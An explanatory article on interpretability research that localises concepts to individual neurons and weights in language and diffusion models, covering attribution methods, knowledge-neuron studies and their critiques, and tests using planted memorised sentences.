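# Localising concepts to individual neurons and weights, and how stable the result is across time steps and inputs

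## What it means to localise a concept in a network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable constants, called weights, which training changes little by little until the outputs are right. Nobody writes a fact or a painter's style into a particular place in the network. Still, a trained language model can complete a sentence about the capital of Canada, and a text-to-image model can produce a cat in the style of Van Gogh, so something in the weights must carry these abilities. To localise a concept, researchers select a small set of the network's parts and try to show that those parts are responsible for it. A concept here can be a fact, an artistic style, a kind of object, nudity or even a single memorised image.

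Researchers localise concepts partly to understand how networks store what they learn, and partly for practical reasons. If a living artist's style depended on a few thousand weights, a model's owner could delete only those weights, with no retraining. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025) aims to remove copied styles and unsafe images in this way.

The parts that a method scores and selects are its units. Mostly these are neurons or weights, which are easy to confuse.

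### Neurons and weights

Much of this work looks at feed-forward layers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, these layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion contain them too. A feed-forward layer takes in a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a first matrix, which gives a longer list. It then passes every entry of that list through a nonlinearity, for instance ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A second matrix brings the list back to its original length. Leaving out constant offsets:

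output = W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

A neuron is one entry of the list in the middle, f(W₁ · x), and its value for a given input is its activation. A weight is one entry of W₁ or W₂ and connects one input channel to one output channel.

Suppose a network has two inputs, three hidden neurons A, B and C, and one output. Neuron A has weight 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. Neuron B has weight 0 on the first input and 2 on the second. Neuron C has weight 1 on both. The weights from A, B and C to the output are 3, 1 and 2, so the network has nine weights, including the two zeros. When both inputs equal 1, the activations of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 2, and the output is 3·1 + 1·2 + 2·2 = 9.

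Silencing neuron C lowers the output to 5. Deleting only the weight from the second input to C lowers C's activation to 1 and the output to 7. The difference is clearer when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The intact layer then outputs 5, silencing C lowers this to 3, and deleting the weight changes nothing. If the first input represents a cat and the second a painter's style, deleting the weight removes some of the style without affecting the cat, while silencing the neuron damages both.

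A layer has far more weights than neurons. The language model that Geva and colleagues studied has 16 layers, each with 4,096 hidden neurons between an input and an output of 1,024 numbers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this fourfold widening as typical. The whole model has 65,536 of these neurons, while each layer alone has about 8.4 million feed-forward weights. Silencing one neuron disables 2,048 weights. So "a tiny fraction of the network" means little unless the reader knows whether it is a fraction of the neurons or of the weights. Some papers also call a single weight a "weight neuron" or simply a "neuron". Chavhan and colleagues use "weight neurons" and warn that these differ from the neurons at a layer's output.

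### Where the prompt enters an image model

A text-to-image model also needs a route from the words to the picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, built that route out of cross-attention layers, and Stable Diffusion is a model of this type. A text encoder first turns the prompt into one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). The layer then multiplies each token's vector by one matrix to get a key and by another to get a value. From each position in the half-finished image it computes a query. The layer's output is

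softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. In words: the layer compares the query of each image position with the key of every token, softmax turns the comparisons into positive shares that add up to 1, and the position receives the token values mixed in those shares. The keys therefore govern where in the picture a word has influence, and the values govern what that influence consists of. Both matrices are natural places to look for a concept that a user summons by name.

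Geva and colleagues also use the terms "keys" and "values", but they mean the fixed incoming and outgoing weights of a feed-forward neuron. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that the shared name is a coincidence.

### One set of weights, many denoising steps

A diffusion model does not produce its picture in one go. It starts from random noise, and at each denoising step the network estimates how much of the current picture is noise. The sampling procedure subtracts a portion of that estimate and runs the network again on the result. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 such steps; Chavhan and colleagues use 50. (Papers usually number the steps downwards, so a high t is an early, noisy step. Here step 1 is the first pass over pure noise.)

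Ho and colleagues share the parameters across all steps and supply the step number as an extra input. The weights are therefore the same at step 5 and step 40, and only the activations differ. Suppose a weight of 0.5 leads out of a neuron whose activation is 4 at step 5 and 0 at step 40. The weight adds 2 to the layer's output at step 5 and nothing at step 40. A researcher would therefore call the weight important if they scored it at step 5 but discard it if they looked only at step 40.

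Activations change considerably across time steps. In *Chameleon*, Sanyal and Chinchali (2026) measured this change because they wanted to store the model's numbers in fewer bits. They used kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has many extreme values and equals 3 for a bell curve. It exceeded 5 early in generation and was often below 3 near the end, with the drop coming at different times in different layers. *TASQ* (2026) reports that in the early blocks of the model SANA-1.6B, activations tend to shrink steadily over 20 steps, while in deeper blocks they can rise to a peak around the middle. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly reports differences among eight attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer: one was most active early, another in the middle, and two stayed flat. That study sampled only four time steps, and it measured how much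 the activations varied, not how much the picture depended on them.

Ho and colleagues saw large-scale features appear first and details last as images formed, which suggests that composition and fine texture may depend on different steps. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) tested diffusion models as image classifiers and found that the most useful steps varied with the model and the task, so no single step is always the right one to examine.

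Cross-attention is a partial exception because, in the formula of Rombach and colleagues, the keys and values depend only on the prompt. They stay the same at every step, while the queries change. A score computed from the inputs to the key and value matrices would therefore stay constant across steps, even though the effect of those matrices on the picture can change.

### From a choice of unit to a test

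Nearly all methods for localising a concept have four stages. The researcher chooses a kind of unit, scores every unit of that kind, combines the scores over inputs (and, in diffusion models, over denoising steps) to select units, and tests the selection by ablation, which means setting the selected units to zero or a neutral value to see what changes.

The unit a method searches over limits what it can find. In the layer with the cat and the style, a search over whole neurons could not have separated the two inputs to C.

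Scoring needs a number for each unit, the attribution score, which estimates how much the unit contributes. There are four common families:

- Activation size measures how strongly a neuron responds when the concept is present.
- Weight times activation multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the signal that reaches it.
- Gradient scores measure how much the output would change if the unit changed very slightly.
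- The measured effect of ablation is the change that follows when the researcher removes the unit and runs the network again.

They need not agree, even in a network with three neurons. With both inputs equal to 1, the layer described above gives:

| Hidden neuron | Activation | Gradient | Outgoing weight × activation | Fall in output when silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
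| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

B and C tie for first place by activation and A comes last, but A comes first by gradient. The last two columns match only because nothing follows this layer. In a deep network, later layers can amplify a neuron's contribution, cancel it or make up for its loss, so weight times activation is only a guess about the effect of removal. Researchers still use such guesses because they take much less computation. Ablating all 65,536 neurons of the model that Geva and colleagues studied one at a time takes 65,536 runs for a single prompt, while one forward and one backward pass give a gradient for every neuron.

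A unit may score high for "a cat in Van Gogh style" because it helps to draw cats. Many methods therefore use contrast prompts, pairs that differ only in whether they name the concept. Chavhan and colleagues, for example, compare prompts like this one with plain "a cat" and look for units that score higher when the prompt names the painter.

How a researcher combines scores across time steps can determine which units are selected. Suppose one weight contributes 2 at each of the first 10 of 50 steps and nothing afterwards, while another contributes 0.5 at every step. Averaging over all steps gives the first weight 0.4 and the second 0.5, so the second ranks higher. Ranking by highest single value reverses the order. A researcher can also select units separately at each step, recording them in a mask (a table of ones and zeros marking the selected units), and then keep either every unit that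 appears in any mask or only those that appear in most of them. Researchers face the same choice when combining results across prompts. None of these rules is wrong, but they favour different units, so a concept that the network builds up briefly at the start will look different under each.

Ablating a neuron by setting it to zero can remove more than the concept's contribution. If a neuron normally sits at 5 and rises to 7 when the concept is present, setting it to zero removes both the extra 2 and the baseline of 5, which later layers may rely on. In diffusion models, researchers can switch a neuron off for a few time steps, but pruning a weight removes it permanently from all of them. A weight selected for its effect at step 5 is then also missing at step 40, where it may have been doing something unrelated.

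### Three claims that come apart

If the test succeeds, the pruned model no longer produces images in Van Gogh's style. Saying that the researchers have therefore located the style makes three claims, which need separate evidence.

Removal is the claim that ablating the selected units makes the concept disappear. Removal alone proves little, because destroying half the network would also remove a concept such as Van Gogh. Specificity is the claim that the ablation does not damage other content. Selection stability is the claim that the method picks the same units when the prompts, the random seed (which fixes the starting noise) or the denoising steps change.

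Removing the selected neurons can remove a concept even when different inputs lead to different selections. Suppose four neurons, P, Q, R and S, each add 1 to a total, and a style becomes visible only when the total reaches 3. A researcher using one batch of prompts selects P and Q, and cutting them lowers the total to 2, so the style disappears. A colleague using a different batch selects R and S, and cutting those has the same effect. Both would report localising the style to two neurons, but their selections have no neurons in common. Each has found one way to push the shared total below the threshold. This could happen in real layers, where many neurons contribute to the output. In the model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of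 every individual neuron in it.

Researchers usually measure selection stability by dividing the number of units that two selections share by the number that appear in either. For P, Q and R, S, which share no units, this gives zero. Two random selections of 1% of the units each will share about 1% of their members, so a modest overlap can be well above chance even when most of the selected units change from one run to the next.

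Units can be found consistently without being specific to the concept. A neuron that responds to every human face will appear in every search for a particular actor, and silencing it will also spoil portraits of other people. Units can also contribute to a concept even when removing them has no visible effect. If P and Q alone were enough to produce the style, and so were R and S, removing either pair would change nothing visible, although both pairs were contributing.

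Researchers who edit facts in language models use similar tests. Niu and colleagues list the usual ones as reliability (the output changes as intended), generality (the change also holds when the question is rephrased) and locality (unrelated facts stay as they were). Reliability and locality correspond closely to removal and specificity. Generality differs from selection stability because it keeps the edited units fixed and varies the question put to the edited model. Testing selection stability requires returning to the unedited model and repeating the search with other inputs. A method can pass the generality test and fail the selection stability test, as in the example with P, Q, R and S, where either cut would hold up under any rewording.

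### Why one unit may serve several concepts

Specificity is hard to establish because many neurons respond to more than one kind of input. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to many unrelated features of the input, and notes that work by Geoffrey Hinton discussed the possibility in 1981. Geva and colleagues asked human experts to examine the texts that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled neurons, and the experts found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some of those patterns were related (one neuron responded to military texts and to text ending in "base"), so the figure is not a count of unrelated concepts, but it does suggest that neurons do not normally respond to just one pattern.

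The best-known explanation is superposition, and its standard source is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), which treats each feature as a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons if it lets their directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others seem slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, they are seldom active together, and a nonlinearity such as ReLU can filter out much of the interference.

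Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks that compressed five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

In the pentagon, superposition would prevent an ablation test from removing one feature without damaging others. If the first feature points exactly along neuron 1, with neuron 2 at right angles to it, silencing neuron 1 removes that feature completely, so the removal test succeeds. But the other four features also have components along neuron 1, so the two neighbouring features each lose about 10% of their squared length and the two on the far side each lose about 65%. Silencing neuron 2 instead spares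 the first feature and damages the other four.

Elhage and colleagues themselves call it very unclear what generalises from their toy networks to real ones. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also explain in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. If two features lie along two neurons, one each, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and do not overlap. Random starting weights can also lead training to put several features on one neuron, even when the layer has neurons to spare. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons. The directions must overlap, and it must still be possible to recover each feature to within a stated error.

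Silencing a single neuron will damage other features whether the features are only rotated relative to the neurons or their directions overlap, but the cause matters when choosing which unit to study. If the features are only rotated, a better set of axes separates them completely, and deleting one direction leaves the others intact. This is one reason some researchers score learned directions, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, instead of neurons. If the directions overlap, deleting one also removes part of its neighbours, whichever axes are used.

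## Knowledge neurons: facts traced to single neurons in language models

Facts are a good place to begin because a language model has no denoising steps, so only the input varies, and researchers can check its answer to a factual question. People can also word the same fact in many ways, so researchers can test selection stability by seeing whether different wordings lead to the same neurons.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, argued that a handful of feed-forward neurons express any given fact, and named them knowledge neurons. They studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in a text, using a version with 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in total. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). BERT receives "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and it counts as knowing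 the fact if its top prediction is "Dublin". The search for knowledge neurons covers only activations at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, so it excludes anything the network computes at the word "Ireland".

### Scoring neurons with integrated gradients

Dai and colleagues calculated the attribution score using integrated gradients, a technique that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. An ordinary gradient, taken at the neuron's current activation, is misleading when the neuron's effect has levelled off. For example, raising a neuron's activation from 0 to 1 might increase the probability of "Dublin" from 0.2 to 0.8, while raising it further to its actual value of 4 adds nothing. The gradient at 4 is then zero, even though setting the activation to 0 would lower the probability by 0.6.

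Integrated gradients avoid this by collecting the gradient all the way from zero to the actual value. For a neuron w with actual activation w̄:

Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄) / ∂w] dα

P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is αw̄. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, w̄. The derivative is the slope of the probability at each point, and the integral averages that slope over the path. Multiplying the average by w̄ gives the total change in probability. In the example, the slope is 0.6 for the first quarter of the path and zero afterwards, so the average is 0.15 and the score is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with a sum over 20 points.

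Taken literally, the formula varies one neuron's activation and holds the others fixed. The integral then equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is exactly how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were silenced. In practice the score was probably an estimate of this ablation effect. The search took 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts, far too little time to vary 36,864 neurons one by one, so the program presumably varied many at once. Either way, a neuron scores high because silencing it should make the answer less likely, which limits how much a later suppression test can prove.

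### The paraphrase filter

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues first kept every neuron that scored above 20% of the highest score. They expected this coarse set to include neurons unrelated to the fact, such as ones that handle the grammar of the sentence. To filter these out, they compared prompts that express the same fact in different words. They reasoned that if the wordings differ enough, the prompts should share the neurons for the fact but not those for the wording. They took their prompts from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written templates with an average of 8.63 wordings per relation, which covered 27,738 facts. They kept only neurons that appeared in the coarse sets of more than a certain share of the prompts, with the threshold initially set at 70%.

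With nine prompts and a 70% threshold, a neuron is kept only if it appears in at least seven coarse sets. A neuron that appears in only six is excluded, even if it has the highest score in all six.

This rule selects for consistency across inputs. The researchers discarded neurons that did not recur across wordings, so the recurrence of the remaining ones is not evidence that the fact has a fixed location. A better test would be how much the sets overlapped before filtering.

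The filter also largely determines how many neurons a fact appears to occupy. Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, but they had adjusted the threshold for each relation in steps of 5 percentage points until the average was between two and five. When Niu and colleagues repeated the search on BERT with the threshold fixed at 70%, the average ranged from about 0.2 neurons per fact for one relation to 29 for another.

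Comparing wordings also can't remove everything unrelated to the fact. All the prompts for a fact have the same subject and answer, so a neuron that pushes BERT towards "Dublin" in any sentence about Ireland would pass. A neuron that promotes the names of capitals in general might also pass. Dai and colleagues checked for this by counting the neurons that pairs of facts had in common. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When they selected neurons by activation size instead, the figures were 2.85 and 1.92. The gradient score is therefore much better at avoiding neurons that are active most of the time, although more than a quarter of a typical fact's neurons still reappear in another fact of the same kind.

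### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

Dai and colleagues then set the selected neurons to zero, and the probability of the correct answer fell by 29.03% on average. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing and doubling neurons selected by activation size lowered the probability by 1.47% and 1.27%, respectively.

Changing about four of 36,864 neurons has a strikingly large effect on the answer's probability. But the changes are relative, so suppression lowers a probability of 0.5 to about 0.35, and in many cases the fact is weakened but not erased. The comparison also favours the knowledge-neuron method, because only that method selects neurons for their estimated effect on the answer. Amplification is a more informative test than suppression, because the score covers only activations between zero and the normal value, and doubling goes beyond that range.

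Dai and colleagues also tested text from outside ParaRel. They collected web pages through Bing, blanked out a word and measured the neurons' activations at the blank. A fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 in texts that contained both its subject and its answer, compared with 0.019 in texts that contained only the subject and −0.018 in random texts. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active in sentences stating that Dublin is the capital, and least active in sentences that only described it as a place to visit. So the neurons respond to more than the two names, but the test doesn't show whether they store the fact or become active whenever BERT is about to predict a capital.

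Dai and colleagues also found some evidence that the neurons were specific, at least to whole relations. They took the 20 neurons identified most often across the facts of one relation and set their outgoing weights to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For places of birth, perplexity rose by 106.6%, while for all other relations together it rose by 1.1%. The effect was less specific for work locations (141.2% against 10.1%) and citizenship (36.7% against 4.2%). When they tried to change single facts in a small trial, the new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

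### The same search finds grammar

If this search finds stored facts, it should find something different when the target is not a fact. Niu and colleagues tested this with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that are identical except for one grammatical mistake in the second sentence. One set contains 1,000 pairs like "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They blanked out the determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") and treated the correct one as the answer, as Dai and colleagues had done with "Dublin". They ran the search for 283 combinations of determiner and noun, each in 1,000 different sentences.

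In BERT, the search found one neuron for the plural and one for the singular. It selected the plural neuron for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It selected the singular neuron for roughly 75% to 93% of the singular combinations, though the main text and the appendix give slightly different figures. The two neurons lie in the tenth and eleventh of BERT's 12 layers, and the neurons that the search selects for facts are also concentrated in the topmost layers.

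Niu and colleagues compared how sharply grammar and facts localise. One of their measures is the number of neurons that survive a fixed 70% filter. Another, R², needs no threshold at all. It treats the scores of all neurons for one prompt as a vector, scales every vector to length 1 and stacks the n vectors into a matrix with largest singular value σ₁:

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

If all prompts produce the same pattern of scores, R² is 1, and if the patterns are all at right angles, it is 0. For two prompts it is simply the size of the cosine of the angle between them. R² is therefore a measure of selection stability that does not depend on where anyone draws the line between selected and unselected neurons. The ranges below run over the different grammar tests and the different relations:

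| Model | Neurons at 70%, grammar | Neurons at 70%, facts | R², grammar | R², facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.9–9.8 | 0.2–29.0 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.1–1.3 | 1.5–42.1 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
| LLaMA-2 | 3.4–4.9 | 0.04–18.1 | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

They conclude that grammar and facts localise to a comparable degree. This holds for BERT and LLaMA-2, where the figures for grammar fall within the range for facts, but not for GPT-2, where every grammar test scores lower than every factual relation on both measures.

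Silencing BERT's plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words, including words such as "two", "both" and "several" that were not used to find the neuron. Most singular words became more likely. The probability of "scattered" also fell significantly, although it is not a plural word. It usually comes before plural nouns, but "scattered rioting" is also correct. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron follows which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

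The edits also rarely changed BERT's choice. It preferred the correct determiner in 100% of the pairs before the edit and 94.8% afterwards. In three similar tests, this share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Yunzhi Yao and colleagues edited knowledge neurons in two other models and obtained the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases.

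The argument against knowledge neurons is that the usual tests cannot show that a neuron stores a fact. These tests check whether a search narrows down to very few neurons, whether the same neurons recur across prompts, and whether changing them shifts the probability of the answer. The plural neuron passes all three, yet choosing "those" over "that" is not knowledge about the world. On this view, the tests find neurons near the output that make certain words more likely, and Niu and colleagues call what these neurons store "token expression patterns". The final choice of word still depends on the rest of the network.

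This weakens the evidence for knowledge neurons but doesn't prove that facts are stored elsewhere. A defender could reply that feed-forward layers store both grammar and facts, and that losing one contributor out of many should have only a modest effect. The "scattered" result is harder to answer, but it concerns grammar, and applying it to facts is an inference. The appendix gives some support to the view that these neurons promote particular words. When the blank was the noun, which can be any of many words, Niu and colleagues listed more than 20 neurons in BERT each for the singular and the plural. They found a single neuron for each only when the answer had to be one of four determiners.

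### When paraphrases lead to different neurons

Dai and colleagues assumed that the wordings of a fact share its neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption directly by running the search separately for each wording and comparing the sets. A strict version of the usual overlap measure would count only neurons that appear in every set. They chose a more lenient one, the consistency score:

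CS = (neurons that appear in at least two sets) / (neurons that appear in any set)

Suppose three wordings of a fact select the neurons {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G, H}. Eight different neurons appear, and only A appears more than once, so the consistency score is 1/8, or 0.125. The strict measure would give zero.

Chen and colleagues classed a fact as inconsistent if its score was below 0.1, so the fact in the example would pass. Even so, many real facts failed. To guard against the quirks of any single method they used three, the one by Dai and colleagues and two later ones, on about 27,600 facts from ParaRel:

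| Model | Facts that fail with the 2021 method | Facts that fail with all three methods | Average score of facts that pass (2021 method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60% | 55% | 0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 84% | 77% | 0.16 |

The last column shows that even among the facts that count as consistent, about four in five of the selected neurons appear for only one wording. The share of failures rises from the oldest model to the newest. This suggests that knowledge neurons are not more consistent in larger models, but three models that also differ in design and training are too few to establish a trend.

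For inconsistent facts, the neurons found with one wording matter more for that wording than for others. Chen and colleagues tested this by setting the corresponding weights to zero. In LLaMA3-8b, the erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on the original wording of inconsistent facts and only 0.04 on the other wordings. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Noise in the three methods, which are all variants of integrated gradients, would not produce this difference alone. If each wording merely turned up a different sample from one larger group of neurons that serves the fact under every wording, erasing the neurons found with one wording should weaken the fact equally under the others.

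Erasing the neurons of all the wordings together made the facts harder to retrieve under other wordings, raising the score from 0.04 to 0.40, but it also did more damage to the rest of the model. The score for leaving unrelated questions intact fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 105%, compared with 5% when the researchers erased the neurons of only one wording. In GPT-2, perplexity rose by 202%.

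In this case, both the neurons selected and the effect of cutting them change with the prompt's wording. This is worse than the case with neurons P, Q, R and S, where two searches found different neurons but cutting either set removed the style for every prompt.

### Does location depend on the question?

Chen and colleagues propose query localisation as a replacement for the assumption that a fact has a location. On this account, neurons are associated with the question asked of the model, and facts with a stable set of neurons are a special case. The attention layers select which neurons become active for a given question.

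To test the first half of the proposal, Chen and colleagues asked a question in one wording while suppressing or amplifying different sets of neurons. For inconsistent facts, the neurons found with that wording had a large effect on the answer. Neurons found with other wordings had much less effect, especially those that all the other wordings shared. To test the role of attention, they weakened the attention to tokens that receive unusually high amounts of it. This lowered the activations of the neurons found with the question's own wording, but barely changed those of neurons from other wordings or random neurons. Strengthening attention had a smaller effect on the answer, and they infer that attention selects knowledge without storing it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because neurons late in a transformer depend on attention to bring them information from the subject of the sentence,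 so weakening attention should lower their activations wherever the fact is stored.

A change to the selection rule gave a more surprising result. Chen and colleagues rated each neuron by its average score over all the wordings, minus a penalty for variation:

CAS = 0.7 · (mean score) − 0.3 · (standard deviation of the score)

A neuron that scores 1 for half of the wordings and 0 for the rest gets 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20. A neuron that scores 0.4 for every wording gets 0.28 and ranks higher, despite its lower peak. When neurons selected this way were erased, inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b scored 0.30 on other wordings, up from 0.04, and the score for unrelated questions stayed at 0.88. Perplexity rose by 9%.

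This is some evidence against the idea that the neurons for these facts are specific to particular questions. Some neurons seem to contribute moderately to a fact under many wordings, and a search that keeps only the top-scoring neurons for each wording tends to miss them. The cut-off may therefore cause some of the inconsistency. However, the erasure still fails on most wordings.

### Degenerate knowledge neurons

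Another reason why searches disagree, and why silencing a few neurons often leaves the answer standing, could be that the network has more than one way to produce it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for such cases and called them degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. A set of neurons is degenerate for a fact if two conditions hold:

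- silencing any part of the set lowers the probability of the correct answer by no more than a small threshold
- silencing the whole set lowers it by more than a larger threshold.

In the simplest case, the answer has a probability of 0.8 when at least one of two neurons is active and 0.1 when both are silent. Chen and colleagues stress that such neurons are not simply redundant, since each may also serve facts that the other does not. Deleting one could therefore impair the model's recall of those facts.

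The number of possible subsets grows too quickly to check them all, so they searched only for pairs. They silenced each knowledge neuron alone, kept those whose silencing made little difference, and then silenced these two at a time. They found degenerate pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT and in the ordinary BERT and GPT-2, so the pairs are not simply one copy of the fact for each language.

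Degeneracy is a serious problem for any method that scores neurons one by one. In the example, silencing either neuron alone changes nothing, so the formula of Dai and colleagues, taken literally, gives both a score of zero. The search for pairs starts with neurons that have already passed an attribution threshold, so it can miss the most perfectly degenerate pairs, and the number it finds is best read as a lower limit.

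It is less certain that the members of a pair each hold the same fact. In a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues used degenerate neurons to tell true statements from false ones, counting a statement as true if the neurons' average activation was high enough. This raised the ordinary BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.460 to 0.535. But they had found those neurons using other facts of the same type. If neurons found using one country's capital help to check another's, they respond at least partly to the relation between countries and their capitals.

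### Better filters and more varied queries

Researchers who still find knowledge neurons useful have mostly blamed the method used to find them. One criticism is that the 2021 score starts integrated gradients from zero, so it counts a neuron's ordinary activation as part of the fact. In 2023, Chen and colleagues instead blanked out one word of the question at a time and started from the activation that remained, so that only a neuron's rise above that level counts.

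They also made the filter stricter by using translations in place of paraphrases. They ran the search in English and Chinese and kept only the neurons that appeared in both, which they called language-independent knowledge neurons. This should exclude neurons that respond to an English turn of phrase or simply promote one English word.

To test the result, they divided the change in probability for the target fact by the change for an unrelated fact, once for suppression and once for amplification, and added the two ratios. An edit that affected both facts equally would score 2. In multilingual BERT, editing the neurons from one language and testing the fact in the other scored 2.139 for English and 2.292 for Chinese, so these edits were barely specific to the target fact. Editing the language-independent neurons scored 7.175 for Chinese but only 2.359 for English, while editing the neurons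 of both languages one after the other scored 4.092 for Chinese and 3.800 for English. The language-independent neurons therefore gave the best result in Chinese but did clearly worse than the sequential edit in English, and the multilingual GPT showed the same pattern. This is weak evidence for a general store of facts that is independent of language.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), largely the same group, later criticised this approach in *One Mind, Many Tongues* because the search used only one question per fact in each language, and models often answer differently when a question is rephrased. This makes the selection of neurons for each language unreliable, and therefore also the intersection of two such selections. They built a larger test set of more than 170,000 questions, covering 7,849 facts and seven languages from four language families. For each neuron they computed the mean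 and variance of its score over different wordings and used both to select neurons, while also allowing for how well the model handles each language. They report that suppressing or amplifying the selected neurons notably affects the model's recall of the corresponding facts in various languages.

Their criticism also suggests another explanation for the inconsistent facts. If a model gives different answers to different wordings, it may not have learned the fact firmly, and the neurons identified could vary because the model's knowledge of the fact varies with the wording. Chen and colleagues similarly speculated in 2024 that consistent facts may be the ones a model has mastered well. One could test this by comparing consistency scores only for facts that the model gets right under every wording.

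More varied questions help filter out neurons that respond to something incidental, but they cannot settle whether facts have fixed locations. A stricter filter selects more stable neurons for any concept that has some, but it doesn't measure what the discarded neurons contribute. To show that a fact has a fixed location, one would have to show that the selected neurons account for most of it by themselves, and in the erasure tests of Chen and colleagues they did not.

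*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) filters neurons in models that handle images as well as text. It scores the selected neurons on how well silencing them suppresses the target knowledge and how well other knowledge survives. An earlier method, by Pan, did the least harm to other knowledge, which is easy to achieve with neurons that do very little. It also suppressed the target less, and the paper concludes that the neurons Pan's method selected had no strong tie to any particular piece of knowledge.

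## Planted memories and edited facts: testing localisation against a known answer

The dispute over knowledge neurons is hard to settle because nobody knows where BERT stores a given fact, such as the capital of Ireland. Training leaves no record of which weight changes helped the model learn which fact. Researchers can therefore judge a localisation method only by what happens when they ablate or edit the units it selects, and they can agree on those effects but disagree about what they mean. For example, Niu and colleagues accepted that silencing a knowledge neuron shifts the answer, but denied that the neuron stores the fact.

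One way around this is to put a memory into weights chosen beforehand and check whether the methods find it. Another is to train a network to compute its answers along a known route. In a network of only a few neurons, researchers can try every possible sub-network.

### Hiding a sentence in chosen weights

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 sentences in four language models. Each sentence defined something that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training text was older, so they could not have already learned these definitions. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model, randomly picked a small share of its feed-forward neurons across all layers, and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model could reproduce the sentence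 from its first token.

They tested five methods. One uses activation size, and another is the integrated-gradients score of Dai and colleagues. A brute-force method, Zero-Out, silences each neuron alone and measures the effect. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on pruning, and they learn a mask over all the neurons at once. With the model's weights frozen, Hard Concrete adjusts the mask to minimise

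(error on the sentence) + λ · (penalty for keeping neurons)

The error stays low only if the masked model can still reproduce the sentence, while the penalty pushes the mask to close as many neurons as possible. The constant λ sets the balance between the two, and neurons that stay open get high scores.

Each method selected a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer, and Chang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the planted neurons that the method selected. When they planted the sentence in 0.1% of the neurons and each method selected 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models. Random selection would find about 0.5% of them. All five methods did far better than chance, and the two pruning methods clearly beat the other three.

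Recall doesn't count wrong guesses, though. Each method here selected five times as many neurons as had been planted, so at 80% recall, only about 16% of the selected neurons were planted.

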